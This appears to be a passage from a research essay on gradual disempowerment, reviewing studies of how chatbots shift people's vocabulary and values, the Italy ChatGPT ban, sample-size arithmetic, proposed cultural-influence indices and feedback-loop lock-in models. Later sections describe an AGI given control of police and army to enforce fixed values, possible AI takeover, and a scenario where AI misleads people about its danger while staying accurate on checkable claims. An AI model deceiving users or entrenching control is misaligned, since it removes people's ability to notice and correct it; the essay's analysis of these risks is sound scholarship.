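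Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, while two clearly became rarer. ChatGPT might favour these words because they were already becoming more common, so Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates before the real one and found no rise.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

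*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a similar but weaker result in 22 million words of science and technology podcasts. A set of 20 words associated with AI became roughly 23% more common overall after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed. But six of the 20, including "crucial" and "realm", became rarer. The study compared only the periods before and after 2022, and left open whether AI was the cause.

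Together, these studies make a good case that AI systems have changed how some people talk. "Delve" is useful evidence because hardly anything else would make podcasters say it more. The word's spread can show whom AI has influenced, but not how that influence affects their values. Someone can start saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" without changing their opinion of careful work or giving anything up, whereas someone who gives up a belief about marriage or religion can lose friends.

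Changes in word use can also reverse quickly. By early 2026, "delve" was used 15% less than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35% less in a sample of podcasts of all kinds. People had begun to mock it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. This is mildly encouraging, since people can drop an AI habit once they notice it, but a change in values may have no such obvious marker.

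Researchers could track words that carry more moral weight, such as "duty" or "boundaries". But politics, films and therapists also influence how often people use those words, so attributing a change to AI would be much harder.

### Italy's ban and the survey panels

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. A sudden ban in one country lets researchers compare people who lost access with neighbours who kept it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) makes this comparison using more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who were on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

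In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release a piece of software. Their other activity didn't clearly fall, and programmers without an affiliation showed no effect. Releases returned to normal within days. Italians also searched more for ways around the block and made more use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

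Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also used the ban to study share prices in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023). They found that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in firms with less. None of these studies measured people's values.

Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT would have been a poor test of AI's effect on values. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that other tools based on OpenAI's models, such as GitHub Copilot, stayed available. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italy with France and Portugal, warns that users in these countries may differ. More importantly, people's values seldom change in four weeks, and few people had used ChatGPT long enough for losing it to affect their values. A feature that reached some countries years before others would make a much better natural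 experiment, if someone had surveyed values in all of them beforehand.

Survey panels, which question the same people repeatedly, could in principle track values for years, but the ones now running mostly ask what people think of AI. Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen have surveyed the same Americans six times about their use of AI and attitudes toward it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each and breaks down the answers by how much respondents use AI, but these questions are also about AI.

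Adding questions about family, religion and freedom to these panels would be cheap and would show whether users' values changed differently from other people's, but not why. For example, a man who turns to a chatbot after his divorce may change his views on marriage because of the divorce rather than the chatbot.

### How many people a study needs

Even a perfect experiment can miss a small effect if it has too few participants. Suppose that researchers randomly divide people into two equal groups and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations. They use the usual two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference. The number of people they need in each group is

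*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Difference between groups (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.22, as with the favourable assistant in 2023 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 0.01 | 156,800 |

Because the formula squares *d*, an effect one fifth the size takes 25 times as many people.

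A shift of 0.02 standard deviations in a population's average view would be too small to notice in daily life. If it happened every year in the same direction, it would reach 0.2 in a decade. Assuming views follow a bell curve, support for a position would then rise from 50% to 58%, enough to turn a tied referendum into an easy win. Support for a fringe position would rise from 5% to 7.4%, an increase of nearly half. Nobody knows whether AI has an effect of this size or whether it would keep adding up, but the argument about culture doesn't depend on change being any faster than this.

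Existing surveys would probably miss a gradual shift in values caused by AI. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 5,119 US adults about AI in February. If half of them used chatbots, a comparison of users with non-users would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. It could reliably detect a difference of about 0.08, which would take four years to build up at 0.02 a year. If non-users picked up half the shift from their friends, the gap would grow half as fast and take eight years to reach that size.

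A bigger sample wouldn't remove existing differences between people who use AI and people who don't. If the two groups already differed by 0.05 standard deviations for other reasons, a survey of a million people would give a precise estimate of AI's effect that was still off by 0.05. Italy's ban avoided that problem but was too short. At 0.02 standard deviations a year, the shift over four weeks would be about 0.0015, and detecting it would take more than six million people in each country.

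Most experiments so far can use small samples because they test deliberately slanted AI. The everyday answers of ordinary chatbots matter more for culture, but their effect is harder to detect. For this reason, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that gave extra weight to models that simply informed people.

### Whether a change is against people's interests

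Even if a study found a shift in values and traced it to AI, people might have changed their minds because they had learned something. To help distinguish learning from manipulation, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing AI's influence with the effect of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens gets balanced information about a policy, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organisers ask for their views before and after. If AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as this process does, its influence is less likely to be manipulation.

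In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, mostly for about ten minutes. Three-quarters discussed policies, drawn from 65 proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest talked about travel. Among those who discussed policies, opinions on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern.

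However, AI did not reproduce another benefit of deliberation. In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after conversations with AI it hardly changed. Opinions overall moved closer together in the polls but spread out slightly with AI, though not clearly more than in the group that talked about travel. Some difference between the polls and the AI conversations is to be expected, since a person talking alone to a chatbot doesn't have to face a neighbour who disagrees.

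This is the best available test of the third question, and its result is fairly reassuring about short conversations on policy. But over half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, which is an odd basis for judging AI's influence. The test would also work less well for slow changes in values, because deliberation, like private reflection, starts from the values people already have.

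The old polls on US politics that Hewitt and colleagues used could still help, because they date from 2019 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Repeating them in the 2030s with the same briefing papers would show whether people with the same information and time to think reached different conclusions. This would separate changes in values from changes in knowledge, though it wouldn't show that AI was responsible.

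### Proposed indices

Another approach is to measure how much of culture people still control, without trying to measure their values. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, which would combine four scores between 0 and 1 for each country or region:

C-HII = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*R* + *w*₄*D*

Citizens' assemblies would choose the weights *w*, which add up to 1. A high score means people still have a lot of influence.

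| Score | How to calculate it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Production (*P*) | 1 minus the AI-made share of people's attention, averaged over fields such as music and news | Human authors who repeat what a chatbot told them |
| Selection (*S*) | The share of decisions about what to show people that had real human oversight, weighted by audience | Editors who can overrule the software but mostly follow it |
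| Participation (*R*) | Time people spend with each other, divided by that time plus time with AI | People who spend less time with anyone |
| Diversity (*D*) | Variety of AI-made culture divided by variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1 | A change of direction that leaves variety the same |

The participation score is the most likely to mislead. A woman who spends four hours a day with friends and one hour with a chatbot scores 0.8, and she still scores 0.8 if those times fall to four minutes and one minute.

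The diversity score could improve just because human-made culture became more uniform, which would make AI-made culture look more varied by comparison. Human-made culture may already be getting slightly more uniform, according to a review of 19 studies that Dolan (2026) describes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Sahoo acknowledges the problem and suggests that the assemblies revise the baseline when necessary. Using a fixed sample of human work from before 2022 as the baseline would be simpler.

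Adding the scores also hides changes that cancel out. With equal weights, production could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 while diversity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and the index wouldn't change. Sahoo partly avoids this by having regulators step in when any single score drops by more than a set amount within 12 months.

But this rule can miss gradual change. If the limit were five percentage points, a score could fall by four points a year, losing 40 points in a decade, without triggering a review. Sahoo argues that harmful cultural change couldn't spread to politics and the economy undetected for longer than the review period, as long as the measurements were accurate and regulators enforced the rules. That holds only if the change is fast enough to cross the limit. Comparing each score with its level in a fixed year, as well as with the year before, would catch gradual change too.

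The index's main limitation is that it measures exposure to AI rather than AI's effects, so it would be a reasonable measure of relative disempowerment but a poor measure of harm. It could fall steeply while people's values stayed the same, for example if AI took over writing weather reports and advertising jingles. It could also stay high while a few widely used chatbots changed what people wanted, because people would still talk mostly with each other.

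The planned Gradual Disempowerment Index would presumably cover the economy and the state as well as culture. That breadth would suit the claim that the three can fail together, but it would make a single number harder to interpret, because rising wages or higher turnout could hide a loss of human influence over culture. Culture may be the part that such an index measures worst, since governments already count wages and votes but nobody routinely tracks where people get their values.

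### A study that could settle more

A long randomised trial would provide much better evidence than anything available now. Researchers could recruit several thousand people, measure their values, and randomly assign them to groups. They would pay one group to avoid AI in their private lives, though members could still use it at work if they had to. They would give the other groups free subscriptions to different models.

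Access alone may not be enough to change beliefs. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a 2019 paper by Chen and Yang, whose experiment gave people in China a way around internet censorship. Access didn't make them want uncensored news, and only those who were also encouraged to read it changed their political beliefs. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a method that could work for AI. Before the 2024 US elections, researchers recommended certain video creators to young adults and offered some of them $20 per quiz for correct answers about the videos. Another group got the same encouragement to follow creators who avoided politics, which helped separate the effect of the content from that of spending more time online. In a study of AI, the equivalent group would use it only for tasks like recipes and spreadsheets.

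The trial would need a group without AI, because comparing models only with each other could miss an influence they share. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how their six models moved opinions. If every model made people slightly less religious, a trial that compared only models would not detect the change.

Measuring the same people repeatedly reduces the numbers required. If people's answers before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.8, researchers who adjust for the earlier answers need only 36% as many participants. On the other hand, many people will ignore the encouragement. If it changes the behaviour of only half of them, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many. To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, each group would then need

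1,570 × 0.36 × 4 ≈ 2,260 people

which a large research grant could pay for. A shift of 0.02 would take about 56,400 people in each group, which it probably couldn't. The affordable version would have to run for five years, so that a shift of 0.02 a year had time to add up to 0.1. Many people would drop out or go back to their old habits before then.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a smaller version of this idea, a six-month field experiment with 600 to 900 people. With 450 people in each of two groups and no adjustment for earlier answers, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.19 standard deviations or more. That would be a very large change for six months, so finding no shift would be weak evidence that AI has no effect.

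Randomising individuals would still miss much of AI's influence, since participants would live among people who use it. Researchers could instead assign whole schools or small towns, so that friends mostly shared the same conditions. This is expensive because people in the same town resemble each other. If 200 people took part in each town and their values had a correlation of 0.02, the trial would need about five times as many people:

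1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 5

The surveys should ask about things far from AI, such as what children should learn, whether people owe anything to their parents and how much they value privacy. Interviewers should ask in person, so that nobody can get an answer from a chatbot. The surveys should also record behaviour, including time with friends, donations and attendance at meetings, since people can adopt new phrases without living differently. Before the trial starts, researchers should ask each model the same questions and publish a prediction of how its users' values will shift. If the values of different models' users then shifted in different directions, as predicted, ordinary social change would be an unlikely explanation.

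To check for hidden influence, researchers could end the trial by telling participants how their model had tended to sway people and having them spend some time without it.

Researchers can't run a trial with a country without AI as the comparison, so they will have to judge slower changes in the whole culture against records from earlier years. A large survey of values now would be much more useful than one in 2030, particularly in places where many people still don't use AI. Researchers also need to record how today's models answer the same questions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o less than two years after its release, and anyone who wants to know in 2036 which values its answers favoured will depend on the records people saved.

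## What would make cultural change irreversible

People in 2036 could learn from saved records how their values had changed, but they might not be able to change them back. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. "Irreversible" can mean that people no longer know how to restore the old culture, that they know how but don't want to, that somebody more powerful stops them, or that going back requires more sacrifice than any group can bear alone.

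### A historical example of each

In the early 19th century, British colonists killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians or drove them off their land, and the Tasmanian languages died with their last speakers. Colonists had written down lists of words but very little grammar, so the information needed to restore the original languages no longer exists. Aboriginal people have since built a new language, palawa kani, from the surviving words.

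Duelling, by contrast, would be easy to bring back, because the Irish rules of 1777 are still in print. It stays in the past because hardly anyone wants to settle an insult with pistols.

Many English Catholics wanted their old religion back after Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass in 1559. Ten years later, rebels in the north tore up the English prayer books in Durham Cathedral and celebrated Mass there. The government crushed the revolt and executed hundreds of people.

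Turkey replaced its Arabic script with a Latin alphabet in 1928, and most Turks today can't read their great-grandparents' letters. Anyone can learn the old script from a book. But a single town that went back to it would have road signs that visitors couldn't read and school leavers who struggled to find work elsewhere.

A culture that people don't want can later become impossible to recover. For example, if nobody wants to learn a craft, the last people who know it eventually die, and nobody is left to teach it.

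### Cultures that came back

For well over a thousand years, hardly anyone spoke Hebrew as a first language, though Jews prayed and wrote in it. From the 1880s, Jewish settlers in Palestine who had grown up with different languages needed a common one, and teachers began using Hebrew in schools. Millions of people now speak it from birth. The Wampanoag people of Massachusetts started with much less, since nobody had spoken their language for about 150 years. From 1993, Jessie Little Doe Baird and others rebuilt it from old documents, including a missionary's 1663 Bible, and Baird's daughter grew up speaking it.

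Ideologies that seem permanent can also collapse. The Khmer Rouge banned religion in Cambodia in the 1970s and treated Buddhist monks as parasites. Vietnam's army overthrew the regime in 1979, monks from Vietnam ordained new Cambodian monks that year, and the great majority of Cambodians are Buddhist again.

Governments can reverse a custom that is hard for people to abandon individually by making everyone switch at once. Okinawa drove on the right under American rule, and no driver could safely have gone back to the left alone. On 30 July 1978, six years after the islands returned to Japan, the whole prefecture switched back to the left.

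These recoveries drew on sources that the change had not reached, such as old books or monks across a border. A worldwide culture transmitted through AI systems might leave far fewer such sources.

### When people and AI learn from each other

Developers train AI systems on what people write and prefer. If those systems then influence what people write and prefer, later systems will learn from people influenced by earlier ones. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that filtering out AI-written text wouldn't solve this, because the systems influence people before anyone records their writing and preferences. The printing press created a similar loop between what people read and what was worth printing, but that loop was slower and easier to see.

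*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could produce *lock-in*, a state in which some values or institutions persist because the means of changing them are gone or too hard to use. The paper models one AI system and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each keeps taking measurements that contain random errors. The people also receive the AI's estimate, and the AI receives theirs.

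People mistake the AI's estimate for independent evidence. Suppose a woman estimates from her own measurements that the answer is 7. The AI combines her estimate with everyone else's and reports the result to her. She treats it as new evidence, although it is partly based on her own estimate. She becomes more confident, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence.

Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. If the AI's trust in each person is *λ*₁ and each person's trust in the AI is *λ*₂, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own, then the group locks in a false answer when

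(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

Below this threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above it, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real measurements add up only at a steady rate, so new evidence never outweighs the early errors. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough to cross the threshold.

Whether having millions of users makes lock-in almost inevitable depends on how the AI combines their views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI averaged people's views, *λ*₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would become *λ*₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. This is plausible for subjects they know little about, but much less so for whether their own marriage is happy. The people in the model also never talk to each other, and the proof concerns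 questions with a true answer, which questions of value may not have.

The simulations use opinions instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played a supposedly expert authority that got its views from the group. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, opinions began in two camps, averaging near the middle, and ended around 0.9.

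An authority that only averaged opinions would have left that group in the middle, so the language model probably shifted the group's opinions itself. The simulated people were also told to keep consulting the authority and received no new evidence from anywhere else. The simulations therefore show how lock-in could happen among language models, but give little idea of how likely it is among people.

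### The evidence from real chats

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. After removing messages that were probably automated, they extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

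To measure diversity, they repeatedly picked two concepts at random and found the smallest branch containing both. If *T* is the size of the whole tree and *B* the size of that branch, the score is

1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log(*T*)

A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are all the same.

Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. If new versions of a model had learned from people whom older versions had influenced, diversity should have started to fall faster when the site switched to a new version. The trend did bend downward at all three switches with enough data. Most other measures of diversity showed the same change, though not at every switch.

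A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change didn't come from different people using the site. After updates, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

The paper acknowledges that this is early evidence of a loop. Something else may have changed at the same time as the models, and people might ask a new version different questions just because it answers differently. The study also measures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them, so it would not distinguish between two people who ask about abortion but want opposite laws.

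A fall in diversity is lock-in only if it lasts when people try to reverse it. A better test would be to take the AI away from some users and check whether their variety of subjects returned.

If the loop is real, it will most likely make people stop wanting the old culture. It could also make that culture harder to recover, because nobody would have a sample of opinion that AI hadn't influenced. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) identifies two choices that matter here: whether everyone shares one AI system or has a personal one, and whether the system learns from what its users write. Personal systems might preserve differences between people, but Qiu and colleagues warn that each person could still end up in a small echo chamber.

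### Assistants that learn a person's past values

A personal assistant could also hold people back if it kept serving the values they used to have. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with four quantities. The world changes at speed *v*, people learn from experience at rate *w*, the assistant updates its picture of its user at rate *λ*, and it pulls the user toward that picture with strength *α*. In a steadily changing world, people's values lag behind by

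*v* × (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*)

With the paper's standard settings of 0.1 for *α* and *λ* and 0.05 for *w*, people are 40 steps behind. They would be 20 steps behind without the assistant, and 24 steps behind with one that updated five times as fast.

Tomašev and colleagues call the worst cases lock-in because, in one simulation, people with a strongly influential assistant stayed badly adapted after a sudden shock. But in the equations for one user and one assistant, both always reach the new values eventually if conditions stop changing after the shock. The model is therefore better evidence for a long delay than for permanent lock-in. It also assumes that adapting to the surrounding society is good for people, which is doubtful if AI has already shaped that society. In that case, an assistant that remembered a user's older values might protect them.

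### Losing teachers and the ability to opt out

Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in a skill once they think AI will take it over. A student has less reason to spend ten years learning to translate poetry if publishers may soon stop paying translators. If each generation of teachers trained only half the successors needed to replace it, 1,000 teachers of a craft would fall to about 31 after five generations and about one after ten.

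This could make part of a culture impossible to recover, because written records often leave out what practitioners know. The explorers who starved on badly prepared nardoo, for example, never worked out the missing steps. AI might preserve such steps better than books do. If it could also teach them, people could recover the skill, but they would depend on AI to do so.

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) considers how AI could weaken or support Hakka, a Chinese language that many families have stopped passing on. If AI handles Hakka badly, speakers may switch to a bigger language and write less in their own, which leaves future models with less to learn from. But AI could also help people produce more Hakka without making it more uniform. The paper treats the effect on actual communities as an open question.

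Depending on AI to take part in culture would mainly make it harder to go back. Suppose employers, universities and friends all communicate through AI assistants. A family could give up its assistant, but the children might miss invitations and have trouble applying for jobs. Many families might prefer to go back if everyone did so together, but none would want to go first.

The Amish show that a determined group can live differently by giving up a great deal. They have their own schools, a shared faith and enough neighbours who live the same way. People without such a community would find it much harder to do the same.

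### Legal rights for AI

Giving AI systems legal rights could prevent people from reversing cultural change even if most of them wanted to. An AI system that could own property, sue and pay for political campaigns could use these rights to defend its position. Companies are a partial precedent. In 2010, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that they could spend unlimited amounts on independent election advertising. Large majorities of Americans have said in polls that they want the ruling overturned, but a constitutional amendment to do so would need the approval of three quarters of the states.

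Still, rights are not always hard to withdraw. After the American Civil War, the Constitution gave Black men the vote, and within a few decades Southern states had taken it away from most of them in practice. How secure a right is depends largely on how much power its holders have. A ban on cruelty to AI systems would therefore be much easier to repeal than a law letting them own companies.

### AI systems that preserve fixed values

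The strongest argument for permanence is that AI could enforce a set of values indefinitely. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would make this possible. Will MacAskill summarises the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government writes a constitution, builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives that AGI control of the police and army. The government also stores copies of the AGI in several places. If later versions start to interpret the constitution differently, the government can reload the original to check them.

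Vallinder explains which causes of cultural change could disappear. Rulers die, and their successors often want something else, but an AGI wouldn't age. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders, but automated ones wouldn't rebel. Rival states win wars, and a world government would have no rivals. New technology also changes what people value. For example, societies that traditionally farmed with the plough, which favoured male strength, still have less equal gender norms. Technological change might slow down, though, once people had invented nearly everything useful.

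Under such a system, people who wanted the old culture would lack the power to restore it. MacAskill expects future rulers to be able to design the preferences of the next generation. If they did, that generation might not want the old culture at all, and a dictatorship would need little surveillance.

He also argues that a government could reach this point by stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". It might first secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% in the first stage and halves in each later one. The chance of staying in power forever is then

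0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65%

If the risk stayed at 20% per stage, the chance of avoiding it would fall to about 11% after ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and would keep falling towards zero.

This route assumes that developers can build an AGI that keeps its goals, though Vallinder notes that if they fail, the AI's own values could be locked in instead. It also requires a ruler, or a group of states bound by treaty, with enormous power. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky names the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years as one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history.

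Gradual cultural change wouldn't by itself create a ruler with the power to fix a society's values. But it could influence which values were popular when someone gained that power, so a change that people might otherwise have reversed in a century could become permanent.

### Reasons to expect change to stay reversible

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later. A coup or an AI takeover could be over before anyone responded, but a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study it. By then they would understand it better and could use powerful AI to help. If everyone faced ruin, they would also have very strong reasons to act.

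The influence of a single conversation can fade quickly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 Americans give advice on real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. Those participants put 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight on personal interests, such as success, than people who only read a fixed AI text. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI. However, all three models moved people in the same direction, so someone who consulted one every day might renew the effect before it faded.

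Cultures also split, which can keep alternatives alive. Vallinder describes how early modern Europe's many rival states made it hard to suppress new ideas, since a scholar in trouble with one ruler could move to another. Rivalry among countries and AI companies could have a similar effect. But formally independent countries can still all make the same choice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, no country allowed trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test the first vaccines.

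Companies replace their models often, so a bias in one model may last only a year or two. Replacing a model helps less if the next one has the same bias. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

People can also recover a culture from archives, as the Wampanoag revival shows, and people today record far more of their lives than any earlier generation did. Archives protect against outright loss, but they don't make people want the old culture or give them the power to restore it.

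### Whether people would notice in time

Davidson was responding to Kulveit and colleagues, who had already warned that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual ways of correcting problems, and that people may not recognise the harm. Time to respond helps only if people can still find out what is happening, agree that it is bad and act together. If AI systems supply the news, advise voters and draft laws, all three abilities could weaken before the damage is obvious.

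In an attempt to make the opposing case, Davidson describes how cultural change might become irreversible. In this scenario, most people prefer AI that plays down the danger, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that it misleads them. The AI remains reliable on anything they can check, which makes its reassurance about the future more convincing. People who see the problem tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks.

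Smoking is a useful comparison. By the 1950s, researchers had good evidence that it caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on it. The response came late, and millions of people died, but the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022. The response came because tobacco companies didn't run the medical journals, the courts or most newspapers. Davidson's optimism is reasonable as long as some of the institutions that detect harm don't rely on the AI systems they are judging. It would be much less reasonable if those institutions all came to use the same few models.

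Deaths from lung cancer are easy to count. If AI led people to care less about friendship, researchers would have no similar count, and people might disagree about whether the change was a loss. The warning about irreversible cultural change is therefore more convincing for slow changes in values than for anything that makes people poor or ill.

### Signs that reversal is getting harder

A rising share of AI-made culture wouldn't show that people could no longer reverse the change. More direct signs would depend on what was stopping people from reversing it.

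| What could prevent reversal | A sign that it is getting worse |
|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Fewer people can teach a skill without AI, and their average age is rising |
| Lack of desire | After a break from AI, people's views return to their earlier position more slowly or less fully than in past trials |
| Lack of power | Voters elect governments that promise to restrict AI, but courts, treaties or AI-funded campaigns keep stopping them |
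| Cost to any one group | Schools and towns that give up AI lose more pupils, jobs or money than similar ones did a few years earlier |

No single sign would show whether a cultural change is irreversible. The average age of a craft's teachers may be rising just because fashions have changed, and a court that blocks a restriction on AI may be protecting people's rights. The speed of recovery is probably the most useful measure, because researchers could track it before any change became permanent.

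Institutions could run regular drills to test whether they can still work without AI. Hospitals already practise working on paper in case their computers fail. A school or town council could spend two weeks a year without AI and record which tasks it couldn't do, what the break cost and how many people wanted to continue without it. Those that start while most of their staff still remember working without AI will have the best baseline for later years.
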